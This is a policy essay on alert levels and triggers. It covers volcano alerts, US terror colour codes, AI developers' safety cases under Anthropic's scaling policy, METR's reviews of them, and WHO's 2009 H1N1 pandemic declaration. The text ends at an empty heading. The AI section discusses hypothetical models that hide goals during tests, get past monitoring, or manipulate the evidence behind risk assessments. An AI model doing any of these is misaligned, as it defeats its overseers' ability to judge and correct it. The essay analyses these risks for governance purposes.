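At Long Valley in California, unrest increased in 1997 a few days before a women's World Cup ski race on Mammoth Mountain. The scientist in charge came close to raising the level but waited a few hours, and the activity subsided. The race was one consideration, though not the deciding one, because an unnecessary cancellation could have been devastating for the town. Elsewhere, a scientist admitted that a small burst of activity might change the colour if a pilot had reported it, but not otherwise. Going to Watch also required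 most observatories to staff the building around the clock.

Fearnley also sat in on a meeting about Mount St. Helens in 2008. Each group of specialists presented its data and took questions, and university partners joined by telephone. Nobody used a probability model. Many thought the volcano was no longer active, but some of the data suggested otherwise, so the scientist in charge kept it at Advisory for another month.

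She concludes that scientists can't keep risk to people out of these decisions and should stop pretending to. They already guess how a warning would affect a ski resort or an airline. Officials who joined the discussion could replace those guesses with knowledge and would hear the scientists' doubts firsthand.

### Papale's alternative

Papale draws the opposite conclusion from the same evidence. Volcanic unrest is continuous, and nothing in nature corresponds to the line between Watch and Warning. He argues that such a line is useful only because people will act when a volcano crosses it. Volcanologists who raise a level therefore trigger actions even if the scale mentions none, so they are making decisions without a mandate. They also have nearly full discretion, because the criteria are mostly words such as "elevated" and "moderate". A tidy set of levels also suggests that they know what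 is happening underground, which they can hardly observe.

He wants scientists to give probabilities, with their uncertainty, and leave thresholds to the authorities. In a 2014 exercise at Campi Flegrei, a volcano on the edge of Naples, scientists calculated each day how likely it was that magma was causing the unrest and that an eruption would follow within a week. An official could compare such a probability with C/L, take political considerations into account and decide.

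Papale makes three exceptions. The first is aviation, where pilots need a fast, standard message and a detour costs so little compared with an aircraft that even a tiny probability of danger justifies it. The second is thinly populated volcanoes, where he accepts simple levels because evacuating everyone is cheap. The third is levels that the authorities define themselves, using the scientists' probabilities. He is mainly concerned with cities such as Naples, Auckland and Quito, where a mistake in either direction would be enormously expensive. The same is usually true at the highest level of a scale, so his first two exceptions rarely apply there.

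His claim that every change of level triggers action is too strong. Potter and colleagues found that most of the actions New Zealand agencies had tied to levels were mild, such as "seek scientific advice" or "review plans". One official said that if a local volcano became active, they would make a phone call without looking at the table. But the same interviews support his worry about motives. Some scientists hesitated to vote for a higher level because they thought officials would overreact, and others voted for one to make officials react.

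Papale's most convincing argument is that scientists distort information when they mix it with policy. If scientists had kept the alert level at Long Valley low because of the ski race, county officials would have thought the volcano was quiet and weighed the cost of cancelling the race against that understated danger. The race would have counted twice, once in setting the level and again in the officials' decision, and nobody outside the observatory could have corrected for it.

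Fearnley has the stronger argument on whether scientists can stay out of decisions about the response. Emergency managers told of a danger ask what the scientist would do, and they will still ask when given a probability such as 17%. Probabilities don't fully separate the scientist's role from the manager's either, since they depend on expert judgment about volcanoes with few recorded eruptions, and a scientist who fears a false alarm can lower a percentage as easily as an alert level. In their reply to Papale, Fearnley and Beaven argue that officials use scientific advice only if they find it credible, relevant to their needs and legitimate in how scientists produced it. Better numbers help mainly with credibility.

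Deciding together takes time, though. A Forest Service manager near St. Helens told Fearnley that it had been "dangerous" in 2004 to sit around discussing the wording of a notice while people close to the volcano didn't know that anything had changed. There is time for a joint discussion during months of slow unrest, but when an eruption may be hours away, the scientists should publish what they know before the debate about the response begins.

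Papale treats Japan as an extreme case of scientists making political decisions. Takagi and Yamasato's account weakens that criticism, because monitoring officials follow published criteria and the local councils have already chosen the actions. The councils make the political judgment earlier, in a calmer setting and with elected authorities taking part, but they must make it without knowing which eruption is coming.

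### Colours without instructions

The strongest counterexample to this view is the Homeland Security Advisory System, which President George W. Bush created in March 2002, six months after the September 11 attacks. Its five colours ran from green, for a low risk of terrorist attack, through blue, yellow and orange to red, for a severe risk. Federal agencies had protective measures for each colour, but ordinary people were mostly told to be vigilant and carry on as normal.

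When the U.S. government raised its terrorism alert level to orange in February 2003, officials advised households to keep plastic sheeting and duct tape in case of a chemical attack. People rushed to buy them, and Tom Ridge, the secretary of homeland security, then had to ask families not to start sealing their doors and windows.

The national level never fell below yellow. The government used red only once, in August 2006, for flights from Britain after the police there uncovered a plot to blow up airliners with liquid explosives. Passengers got a clear instruction that day, a ban on liquids in hand luggage, but it came from a separate security order. The level for air travel then stayed at orange until the system ended in 2011, long after most travellers had stopped noticing it. Volcanologists also worry about levels that stay raised for too long. Fearnley cites the terror alerts as a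 warning, and in Hawaii an eruption that went on for years had made Watch almost meaningless to local officials.

Those who favour description can fairly reply that the colours described very little. An orange alert didn't identify the city in danger, the threat, or how long it would last, usually because the government didn't know or wouldn't reveal these details. A volcano warning concerns one mountain, comes with a text about the likely hazards, and goes to an emergency manager whose job is to respond. The terror alerts went to some 300 million people, almost all of whom lacked the information and authority to make much use of discretion.

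In April 2011 the National Terrorism Advisory System replaced the colours with two kinds of alert, "elevated" for a credible threat and "imminent" for one that is also specific and about to happen. Each alert should explain the threat as far as secrecy allows, recommend steps for the public, and expire on a stated date unless the department extends it. This corrected most of what was wrong with the colours, but the government now had to know a good deal about a threat before it could issue an alert. By December 2015 it had issued none, and the department added a "bulletin" for threats too vague to qualify.

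## The case for requiring a justified argument before proceeding

The terror alerts were of little use because the government often knew too little about a threat to describe it. AI companies have a similar problem with their most capable models, because there is no settled method for measuring how dangerous they are. The highest level therefore has to include a rule for what happens when nobody knows enough, which is that whoever wants to proceed must first show that it is safe.

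The one-hour rule at the imaginary dam was of this kind. It specified who had to prove what, to whom and by when, but not how, so the operator could have lowered the reservoir, inspected the seepage or called in outside engineers.

Requiring a justified argument suits a technology that changes quickly. People can say what a company should be able to show before it uses a future model, even though nobody can yet list the right safeguards for that model.

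### How a safety case works

Engineers use the term "safety case" for a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given use. Britain began requiring safety cases for offshore oil and gas platforms in the early 1990s, after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people. An operator can't run a platform there until the regulator has accepted its safety case.

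The process would start when someone declares that an AI model has reached the highest level. The company would then state the claim it has to defend, which would cover one model and one use. "The model is safe" would be too vague, because a model that is harmless in a sealed test environment may be dangerous once it can change the company's own code.

Next, the company splits the claim into smaller ones, until each is narrow enough for a test or a record to support. A real example is the *Risk Report* that Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, published in August 2026. Its part on misalignment, the danger that a model pursues goals its developers didn't intend, rests on eight claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to be good at acting covertly. Three more concern harmful goals, including those Anthropic knows about and those it may have missed. In another two, Anthropic claims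 that safeguards such as monitoring would probably prevent a catastrophe if a model did have such goals. The last two are that Anthropic has considered the right dangers, and that the risk of someone deliberately building misalignment into a model is low.

Each claim then needs evidence. Anthropic argues that its models are very unlikely to have severe hidden misalignment in all situations, citing its experience with earlier models and with deliberately adversarial training, the way it trained these models, and the results of its alignment tests.

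A simplified version shows how the claims combine. Let c be the chance that a model is able to cause a catastrophe covertly, m the chance that such a model has goals that would lead it to try, and u the chance that monitoring would then miss it. The risk is

P = c × m × u.

With made-up values of 1%, 5% and 20%, the risk is 0.01%, or one in 10,000. A reviewer who trusts the capability tests but gives the company no credit for its alignment work or monitoring has to set m and u at 1, and can conclude only that the risk is no higher than 1%, a hundred times the company's figure. Reviewers should also ask whether the claims could fail together. A model that can hide its goals during tests may also be able to get past the monitoring, in which case 20% is far too low.

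Finally, someone decides whether the case is good enough. If it is, the company may proceed under the conditions the case assumed, so it loses permission if it later switches off the monitoring. If the case is too weak, the company can run more tests, add safeguards or restrict the use until it can defend the claim.

The conditions also need checking afterwards. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed in August that the classifiers it uses to block dangerous requests had a gap for eleven months before it noticed. Any argument that relied on those classifiers was weaker than its readers thought.

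### Anthropic's move from lists to arguments

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, set out fixed actions in what Anthropic (2026) calls "if-then" commitments. If a model passed a certain capability level, a stricter set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level or ASL, had to be in place. Anthropic described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and the levels above it, which were meant for more dangerous models, largely undefined until it knew more.

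Anthropic would pause if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that kept the risk acceptable.

Arguments started to replace lists well before Anthropic dropped that commitment. In October 2024 it replaced tests specified in advance with a requirement for "an affirmative case" that a model was far enough from the next threshold. Under a later version of its policy, it also had to make an affirmative case about misalignment once a model could do the work of an entry-level researcher. Its staff practised for this in 2025 with *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which put the risk from that summer's models at "very low, but not fully negligible". They published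 it with an internal review and a review by METR.

On February 10, 2026, Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not reached the entry-level-researcher threshold. It admitted that ruling out that threshold was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like, and published a report on the risk of sabotage anyway. Two weeks later it released version 3.0 of the policy, which no longer contained the commitment to pause.

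Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) calls a specific list of controls for future capability levels "overly rigid". Instead, it describes the kind of argument a developer should make at each of four thresholds. This version took effect on July 8, 2026, and was still the latest on Anthropic's policy page on December 2.

| Threshold | What a "strong argument" should show | Anthropic's own plan |
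|---|---|---|
| Help with known types of chemical or biological weapon | Individuals and small teams are not significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe | Keep ASL-3 protections or better |
| Help with new types of such weapons | The same for well-funded expert teams | Extend those protections to more uses; advise policymakers on early detection |
| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | AI systems will not commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely | Report on capabilities, monitoring and overall risk |
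| Automated research in key fields | States, company insiders and the models themselves will not cause a catastrophe | Security research, records of all critical AI development, alignment tests and externally reviewed reports |

The arguments get much harder to make towards the bottom of the table. For automated research, a company would probably need controls that even its chief executive couldn't bypass. It would also have to consider that AI systems might have manipulated the evidence, since by then they could be doing much of the research behind the risk assessment.

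But the middle column is Anthropic's recommendation for the whole industry, which the company says it can't commit to following alone. It does firmly commit to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months, explaining whether it thinks the benefits of its models justify the risks. It also publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. Anthropic therefore always has to explain its decision, even when it doesn't have to meet the "strong argument" standard.

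Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary for the research organisation GovAI, noted that Anthropic had dropped the duty to write an affirmative case along with the pause. The version that made arguments central to the policy thus also removed Anthropic's only firm promise to produce such an argument.

### Why Anthropic won't bind itself alone

Anthropic's main reason is a collective action problem. The risk to the world depends on what every developer does, and if a careful company paused while the others went on, the developers with the weakest protections would determine the pace of development. The careful company would also lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models.

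A pause makes the world safer only if the risk from the company's own models is greater than the resulting increase in risk from everyone else's. For example, suppose the company's models pose a risk of 2 percentage points. The pause does harm if competitors take over the company's customers and researchers and their models become 3 points riskier, but it helps if the increase is only 1 point.

Nobody can measure d, and the company estimating it would lose money by pausing. The value of d might even be negative. Williams and Freund think a pause would have been a credible sign of serious danger and could have prompted others to act.

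Anthropic had other reasons for the change. It had expected its thresholds to show clearly when a model became dangerous, but found them ambiguous. By February its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them didn't show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were also ambiguous, and stronger models exist by the time such studies finish.

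A company may also be unable to put some of the higher safeguards in place on its own. Anthropic cites a RAND report on protecting model weights that describes its strictest security level as "currently not possible" and likely to need help from national security agencies. A company that promises to pause until it has such protection may have to pause indefinitely.

Anthropic still commits to delay in two situations, both involving a model that has reached Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research. In the first, Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then delay development and deployment until it has a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong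 argument for its safety. Anthropic will then delay until its own protections are at least as good.

The first of these conditions fails if there is even one close competitor, and the second fails if even one competitor with such a model is careless. Anthropic has therefore not committed to any delay in a tight race against a careless company, although it rewrote the policy for this situation. It does say it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases its commitments don't cover.

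### Who judges the argument

A requirement to justify proceeding is only as strict as the people who judge the justification. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of carrying out the company's scaling policy, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether to proceed. They inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that can elect board members, after approving the report.

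If Anthropic's case depends heavily on marginal risk, which counts only what its models add to existing dangers, the board and the Trust must approve the report themselves.

Outsiders have less influence. Anthropic must obtain an external review only when a report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and the public version omits information readers need to judge the risk. The Trust can request a review at other times, but *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger thezvi, pointed out that it had not done so for the August report. Reviewers may publish their disagreements, but the policy gives them no power to stop a model. In August Anthropic also included Claude's review of its misalignment argument, though Claude was an odd choice of reviewer because the report was about whether Claude models might deceive people.

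Google DeepMind gives the safety case a more definite place in its Frontier Safety Framework, now at version 3.1. Its thresholds are called critical capability levels, and each covers one kind of danger, such as help with cyberattacks. Under version 3, from September 2025, the company releases a model that has reached one of these levels only after an internal governance body has found the safety case adequate. For models that could greatly speed up AI research, a similar review covers large-scale use inside the company, because these models could be dangerous before any customer has access to them.

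Google DeepMind's timing is clearer than Anthropic's, because Google DeepMind ties the argument to a particular decision, while Anthropic publishes most of its Risk Reports on a schedule. But at both companies, the people who judge the case work for the organisation that wants to proceed, whereas an offshore oil operator has to convince an independent regulator.

Anthropic agrees that this is unsatisfactory. It says in its policy that it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must make these arguments and which arguments are good enough.

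### What the promise to pause was worth

Critics argue that Anthropic removed the only clause with any force, its public promise to pause. Williams and Freund argue that breaking this promise would have brought scrutiny and possibly action from regulators, which discouraged releasing a model without adequate safeguards. A company that publishes a report admitting to a high risk but releases the model anyway will probably face a milder reaction. Williams and Freund also expect some other companies to use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises without adding anything in return. Two months later, Meta replaced its commitment to stop development, though this may be a coincidence.

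They also describe Anthropic as "grading its own homework", because it sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to leave out of the public reports.

But the old promise was weaker than many people believed. In 2023 Anthropic reserved the right to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe and AI could help prevent it. The second version of the policy widened this exception to let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent protection.

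Even so, the change reversed the default. Under the old policy, Anthropic started from strong safeguards and could lower them if others were careless. Now it starts from weaker ones and will strengthen them if others do the same or if it is clearly ahead. So when nobody is sure how careful competitors are, Anthropic would keep weaker safeguards, where the old policy would have had it keep strong ones.

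Anthropic replies that it could have kept the promise by defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 loosely enough to make compliance easy, but that this would have undermined the policy's purpose. It preferred to admit what it couldn't do alone. It also kept its existing safeguards, and in April it added a sentence clarifying that it could still pause whenever it thought it should.

Williams and Freund came to agree with much of this argument. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they think a company that retained the promise to pause but planned to use the exception would have had a reason to understate how much risk its models added. They concluded that honesty about constraints is better than a commitment the company won't follow.

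Anthropic has since used its freedom to pause. On November 30, 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it had stopped the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Amodei calls a halt to AI development as a whole "both infeasible and undesirable", but adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*).

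The pause is good evidence that a company can hold back its models without having promised to. A promise is meant for cases where the company's leaders want to continue, and the pause is weaker evidence about what would happen then.

### METR's review of the August argument

The misalignment section of Anthropic's August report is the best test so far of whether a justified argument restrains anyone. In that section, Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". METR published its assessment, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), on October 20.

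METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low. But it called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and it wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made its monitoring look weaker than the public evidence suggested.

METR agreed mainly because the models' capabilities were limited (a low c in the simplified formula), and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training (m and u). Under Anthropic's policy, when the risk first becomes plausible, a case may be "relatively simple" and depend heavily on what the models can't do.

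Such a case gets weaker with every new model. Suppose c rises from 1% to 50% while the company's other two estimates stay the same. The company would then put the risk at 0.5%, which may still look tolerable, but the reviewer who gives no credit for alignment or monitoring could say only that the risk is at most 50%. By the time a model reaches the highest level, the reason that persuaded METR will be largely gone, and Anthropic will have to rely on the parts of the argument that METR found weakest.

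In a May review, METR (2026) accepted the conclusion of a section of Anthropic's February report without accepting the argument for it. The section concluded that there was very little risk that Anthropic's models could automate research, relying partly on a survey of how staff used the model. METR criticised the survey's small sample and the wording of its questions, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on the report's evidence alone. It agreed because its own tests, and the lack of any public report that the model had automated a whole field, supported the same conclusion.

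A reviewer can consistently reject an argument and accept its conclusion, since a student can get the right answer with a faulty proof. A reviewer who knows other facts that bear on the conclusion should use them. For the highest level, the important question is whether the company has to get the conclusion or the argument right.

Imagine a reviewer who thinks there is a 90% chance that a model's risk of catastrophe is only 0.1%, and a 10% chance that everyone has misunderstood the model and the risk is 5%. The reviewer's best guess is the average,

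0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 5% = 0.59%.

Suppose a company's best guess is that a risk is below 1%, but there is a 10% chance that it is 5%. The company may proceed if the rule requires only a best guess below 1%, but must wait if it has to show with 95% confidence that the risk is below 1%. Anthropic asks developers for a "strong argument" but has not set a level of confidence, so people who agree on all the evidence can still disagree about whether a model passes.

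The emergency manager at the imaginary dam applied the stricter rule when she ordered everyone out, even though she may well have thought the dam would probably hold. METR had no power to enforce that rule. Its review appeared more than two months after the report and was based only on the report's internal version. Anthropic had the right to veto the review's publication, but it didn't do so or redact anything. Still, the process didn't require Anthropic to change its plans when the reviewers found the argument inadequate.

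If a company can proceed on a weak argument, its highest level requires only that it write one. That still has some value, because the report gave METR something to criticise and the public learned that an experienced reviewer trusted the models' limits more than Anthropic's precautions. But a company that only has to publish its reasons can still choose its own response, just as a mayor can when a volcano alert is issued.

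### When nobody can make a strong argument

One problem with raising the standard is that perhaps nobody can meet it yet. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, thinks it is too early to concentrate on checking companies' safety cases. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model would try to escape human control, and that companies' claims are too imprecise to verify or disprove. Good results on alignment tests may show only that training taught the models to do well on those tests. She would rather have outside investigators look for new evidence about the danger and publish as much of it as possible, so that other scientists can judge the evaluators too.

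METR now has much closer access to Anthropic than it did for the October review, and has used it to examine how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, explaining that it could help other AI developers move faster. In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk had been low, but thought that Anthropic's models might already have crossed an early warning threshold in July. Readers can't check this disagreement properly without the redacted evidence.

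Cotra's objection is a good reason not to treat a long, neatly numbered document as proof, but a weaker reason to drop the requirement. If nobody can yet show that a model is safe, the requirement makes this clear when the decision is made, and someone has to choose openly between waiting and taking the risk. A strict standard then means stopping, possibly for years, and its supporters should admit this. Anthropic's worry about careless competitors applies to such a stop as much as it did to the old pause.

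A company could reduce that drawback by matching the standard to the action. A reviewer's best guess might be enough for a small, closely watched trial that staff can end the same day. The company should have to rule out a catastrophe with high confidence before it publishes a model's weights, which nobody can take back, or lets a model run large parts of AI research on its own, since mistakes there could carry over into every later model. Under this approach, METR's October judgment would have been enough for limited use of the models it covered, but not for either of those steps.

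## Whether the trigger measures what the actions are for

At the highest level, a company may have to stop or may have to argue its case, but only once its model meets the trigger. The seepage gauge at the imaginary dam measured something close to what the people in the valley feared. Other triggers measure something that usually comes with the harm but can also occur without it, so a mandatory action may begin when there is little to prevent.

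The World Health Organization (WHO) had this problem in 2009. On June 11 it raised its pandemic alert to phase 6, the highest level, for a new H1N1 influenza virus (swine flu) that made most patients only mildly ill. Governments bought vaccine they never used, and people argued for two years about whether WHO had changed its rules.

### The rule and the count on June 11

WHO introduced pandemic phases in 1999 and revised them in 2005 and 2009. The 2009 version came out on April 25, as the virus was spreading in Mexico and the United States. WHO's *Strengthening Response to Pandemics and Other Public-Health Emergencies* (2011), a review by a committee of outside experts led by the American physician Harvey Fineberg, reproduces the phases. These are the top three.

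| Phase | Trigger | What countries should do |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | A new flu virus of animal origin spreads between people well enough to sustain outbreaks in a community | The affected country tries to contain it; others get ready |
| 5 | The virus has caused sustained community outbreaks in at least two countries in one WHO region | Affected countries carry out their national plans; others prepare to do so very soon |
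| 6 | It has also done so in at least one country in another WHO region | The same as in phase 5 |

None of the triggers mentions deaths or serious illness. On the day of the declaration, WHO (2009) published a count of laboratory-confirmed cases for 74 countries, including these six.

| Country | WHO region | Cases | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Americas | 13,217 | 27 |
| Mexico | Americas | 6,241 | 108 |
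| Canada | Americas | 2,446 | 4 |
| Chile | Americas | 1,694 | 2 |
| Australia | Western Pacific | 1,307 | 0 |
| United Kingdom | Europe | 822 | 0 |
| All 74 countries | | 28,774 | 144 |

The outbreaks in Mexico and the United States had been enough for phase 5. Phase 6 required the virus to be spreading within a country in another region, so Chile, which is in the same region, could not trigger it however many cases it had. Australia and Britain could, and CIDRAP News' *WHO declares pandemic of novel H1N1 virus* (2009) reported growing signs that the virus was spreading in both among people who had not caught it abroad. The phase did not depend on the number of deaths. All 144 were in the Americas, so the countries whose outbreaks triggered phase 6 had none.

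WHO was open about this. Its director-general, Margaret Chan, said most patients were recovering fully, "often in the absence of any form of medical treatment" (*Transcript of statement by Margaret Chan, Director-General of the World Health Organization*, 2009). The UN's secretary-general called the new level "a formal statement about the geographic spread of disease" and said it was not in itself a cause for alarm (*Ban stresses preparedness as UN declares global flu pandemic*, UN News, 2009).

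### Why spread stood in for harm

The planners were thinking of a different virus, H5N1 bird flu, which had killed about 60% of the people with confirmed infections but rarely passed from one person to another. If a virus is already known to be deadly, the main thing left to find out is whether it will spread.

The number of deaths is roughly

D = n × f,

where n is the number of people infected and f the share of them who die. Suppose 12 million people catch the virus in a country of 60 million. If 2% of them die, as in the 1918 pandemic, the country loses 240,000 people. If 0.02% die, it loses 2,400. The phases tracked only n, and the people who wrote plans around them assumed that f would be high.

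### What took effect with phase 6

About three-quarters of countries had a pandemic plan in 2009. The guidance called for affected countries to carry out their plans at phase 5, and it added no actions for them at phase 6. When a reporter asked what countries should now do differently, Chan answered mainly that they should stay vigilant. The Fineberg committee later criticised the scale for having more stages than distinct responses.

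But phase 6 had a commercial effect, because some governments had signed advance contracts with vaccine makers that would take effect when WHO declared it. Britain had agreements with GlaxoSmithKline and Baxter for up to 132 million doses, enough for two per person. Germany, which also had an advance contract with GlaxoSmithKline, ordered 50 million. France ordered 94 million that summer, for about €870 million. The industry closely linked the declaration to the start of mass production. Before June 11, Scrip's *When is a pandemic not a pandemic?* complained that WHO was no nearer to either, and warned that changing the criteria would make the timing even more uncertain.

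By January 2010, France was cancelling 50 million vaccine doses and Germany had negotiated its order down to 34 million. Much of the surplus arose because governments had expected to give each person two doses, and trials showed that one was usually enough. France's order was meant to cover about 47 million people, so this finding alone made half of it unnecessary. Critics blamed the phase 6 label, but even a trigger that measured severity perfectly would not have prevented this part of the surplus.

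Ordering vaccine early was also more sensible than it looks in hindsight. A vaccine takes four to six months to make, and the first doses arrived in late September. A government that waited until it knew how deadly the virus was could have received its vaccine after the worst had passed. Even a modest chance of a severe pandemic would justify the price under the rule that volcanologists use for evacuations. The same trigger was also used for closing schools, which a government can do within days and can therefore put off until it has better evidence.

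WHO's *Influenza A (H1N1)* (2009), a statement from its European office, advised countries to adapt their plans to "moderate severity" and to local conditions. Health ministries could follow that advice and scale down their plans, but a contract that depended only on the phase number applied in the same way regardless of severity.

### A severity trigger would have misfired too

One remedy would be to include severity in the trigger. The United States already had a Pandemic Severity Index, based largely on the share of patients who die, which ran from category 1 (below 0.1%) to category 5 (2% or more). But WHO decided in 2008 that no such index could work for all countries. Applied to the June 11 count, the American index gives a different category for each group of patients.

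| Patients | Deaths and cases | Death rate | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mexico | 108 of 6,241 | 1.7% | 4 |
| All countries | 144 of 28,774 | 0.5% | 3 |
| All countries except Mexico | 36 of 22,533 | 0.16% | 2 |
| United States, estimated after the pandemic | About 12,500 of 61 million | 0.02% | 1 |

Early estimates of death rates are often too high because doctors mainly test people who are already very ill. Hospital admission rates were no more reliable, because Mexico at first admitted every known patient to slow the spread, some countries admitted all infected pregnant women, and countries with few beds reported low rates. A government using Mexico's numbers would have prepared for something close to the worst category.

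The reports from Mexican hospitals were also frightening. In a study of 899 patients admitted there that spring, 58 became critically ill and 41% of those died. WHO chose a trigger that laboratories could confirm within weeks, and nobody could have confirmed the severity that quickly.

Calling the pandemic "mild" was only partly right. WHO (2010) had counted just over 18,000 laboratory-confirmed deaths worldwide after a year, but researchers later estimated the actual number at between 150,000 and 575,000. Of the Americans who died, 87% were under 65, and the risk of death for working-age adults was 12 times that of a typical flu season. Whoever sets a severity trigger therefore has to decide which harm matters, because counting deaths gives a very different picture from counting years of life lost.

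WHO called the pandemic "moderate" without defining the term. Its officials explained that most patients recovered by themselves and that health systems were generally coping. This was a reasonable summary, but it was too imprecise to use as a condition in a contract.

### The charges against WHO

The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, a body of legislators from across the continent, led the criticism. Its rapporteur, the British MP Paul Flynn, called the decision to declare a pandemic "unscientific and irrational". In June 2010 the assembly voted 60 to 1, with one abstention, for a resolution demanding more transparency, according to *WHO Flu Misconduct Debate Polarising As Independent Review Advances* (Mara, 2010).

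The Council of Europe saw the deletion of a phrase from WHO's website as a change of definition that let WHO declare a pandemic without showing that the disease was serious. Since 2003, WHO's web page on pandemic preparedness had described an influenza pandemic as several simultaneous epidemics "with enormous numbers of deaths and illness". WHO removed those words on May 4, 2009, after a CNN reporter asked about them, and declared a pandemic five weeks later.

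Another problem was secrecy. WHO's director-general had relied on an Emergency Committee of outside experts, whose names WHO withheld until August 10, 2010, the day it declared the H1N1 pandemic over. Until then, nobody outside WHO could check whether any of them had an interest in vaccine sales.

The evidence about industry ties came from an investigation by Deborah Cohen and Philip Carter in the *BMJ*, a British medical journal. They found that experts who helped write WHO's 2004 guidance on pandemic drugs and vaccines had done paid work for companies that made these products, and that WHO had not made this public. The journal's editor, Fiona Godlee, called the secrecy around the H1N1 decisions "egregious". She also admitted that she had overestimated in her editorial what manufacturers earned from the vaccines.

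### WHO's defence and the Fineberg committee

WHO replied that the deleted phrase described pandemics but had never been part of a formal definition. It had withheld the committee's names to protect the members from outside pressure, and it denied that companies had influenced its decisions.

The most serious charge against WHO was commercial influence. The Fineberg committee interviewed staff, advisers and company representatives, read internal documents, and found no evidence of it. The committee also pointed out that WHO had waited until the spread was undeniable, which is hard to reconcile with rushing to enrich vaccine makers.

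But the committee also criticised WHO for changing the web page without explanation, for keeping the names secret during an emergency that lasted more than a year, and for managing conflicts of interest poorly. Five members of the Emergency Committee and one adviser had declared possible conflicts, but WHO had judged none serious enough to exclude anyone.

The review had its own problem with independence. WHO had appointed the committee that carried it out. John Mackenzie, an original member who withdrew, had chaired the Emergency Committee whose advice the review was supposed to examine. The review committee found no commercial influence, and this is still good evidence against it, since the committee had access to documents the critics had never seen and no critic had produced direct proof.

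### Why both sides were partly right

In *The elusive definition of pandemic influenza*, Doshi found that WHO had never had a formal definition of pandemic influenza, so it could not have changed one. Neither side had noticed that ten years of WHO guidelines defined only the phases.

That supports WHO on the narrow point, because the deleted phrase had no bearing on phase 6. But WHO had played down the phrase by saying it had been on its website "for some months", when it had been at the top of the page for more than six years and matched the descriptions in WHO's policy documents.

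The phase criteria, however, had changed. Under the 2005 guidance a pandemic virus had to be a new subtype, and H1N1 was an old one. The 2009 guidance required only a new "reassortant", a virus that combines genes from different flu viruses. The critics could have built a stronger case on this change than on the web page. But WHO probably didn't make the change because of swine flu, since the revision began in November 2007 and a draft was open for public comment in late 2008, months before anyone had identified the virus.

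The deleted phrase also matters because it described the disaster that governments had in mind when they wrote their plans and signed their contracts. Deleting it made WHO's page consistent with the trigger, but the plans and contracts were still designed for a disaster with enormous numbers of deaths.

Doshi therefore thinks that the word "pandemic" has to imply severity, because separate pandemic plans make sense only if the disease calls for a different response from ordinary flu. The European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control disagrees in part. Its *Issues around the definitions and severity of pandemic influenza* notes that the outbreak met the long-standing dictionary definition, an epidemic over a very wide area that usually affects many people. Epidemiologists can reasonably keep that definition, but a finance ministry can't use it to decide whether to buy 94 million doses.

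Doshi also argues that in a truly severe pandemic few people would need convincing to act. This is true of closing schools, but it is a poor argument about vaccines, because it may be too late to make them by the time everyone is convinced.

### Separating the phases from national action

The Fineberg committee recommended measuring the severity of every flu epidemic, so that countries could compare the next pandemic with ordinary years. It also wanted numerical definitions of "mild", "moderate" and "severe". A more basic obstacle was the lack of a widely used global standard for what counts as a severe respiratory infection. According to *Revision of clinical case definitions*, this had "greatly hampered" attempts to understand the 2009 pandemic. In 2017, WHO published a method for rating an epidemic separately on how easily it spreads, how ill people become and how much strain it causes.

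In 2013 WHO replaced the old scale with four phases, called interpandemic, alert, pandemic and transition. It encouraged countries to assess their own risk and make their own plans for measures such as closing schools (Medical Xpress, *WHO simplifies pandemic alert system after criticism*, 2013). Most volcano observatories likewise separate the alert level from decisions about how to respond.

The trigger hardly improved. WHO now defined a pandemic as a period of "global spread of human influenza caused by a new subtype", which still doesn't include severity. A literal reading would also exclude the 2009 virus. WHO fixed the mismatch between the trigger and the actions mainly by no longer tying the actions to the label.

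The downside of that became clear with COVID-19. On January 30, 2020, WHO declared a "public health emergency of international concern". This was then the only formal alarm under the International Health Regulations, the binding agreement between states on reporting and controlling outbreaks. Many governments did little until March 11, when WHO's director-general called the outbreak a pandemic, a word that had no legal effect.

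### The "pandemic emergency" of 2024

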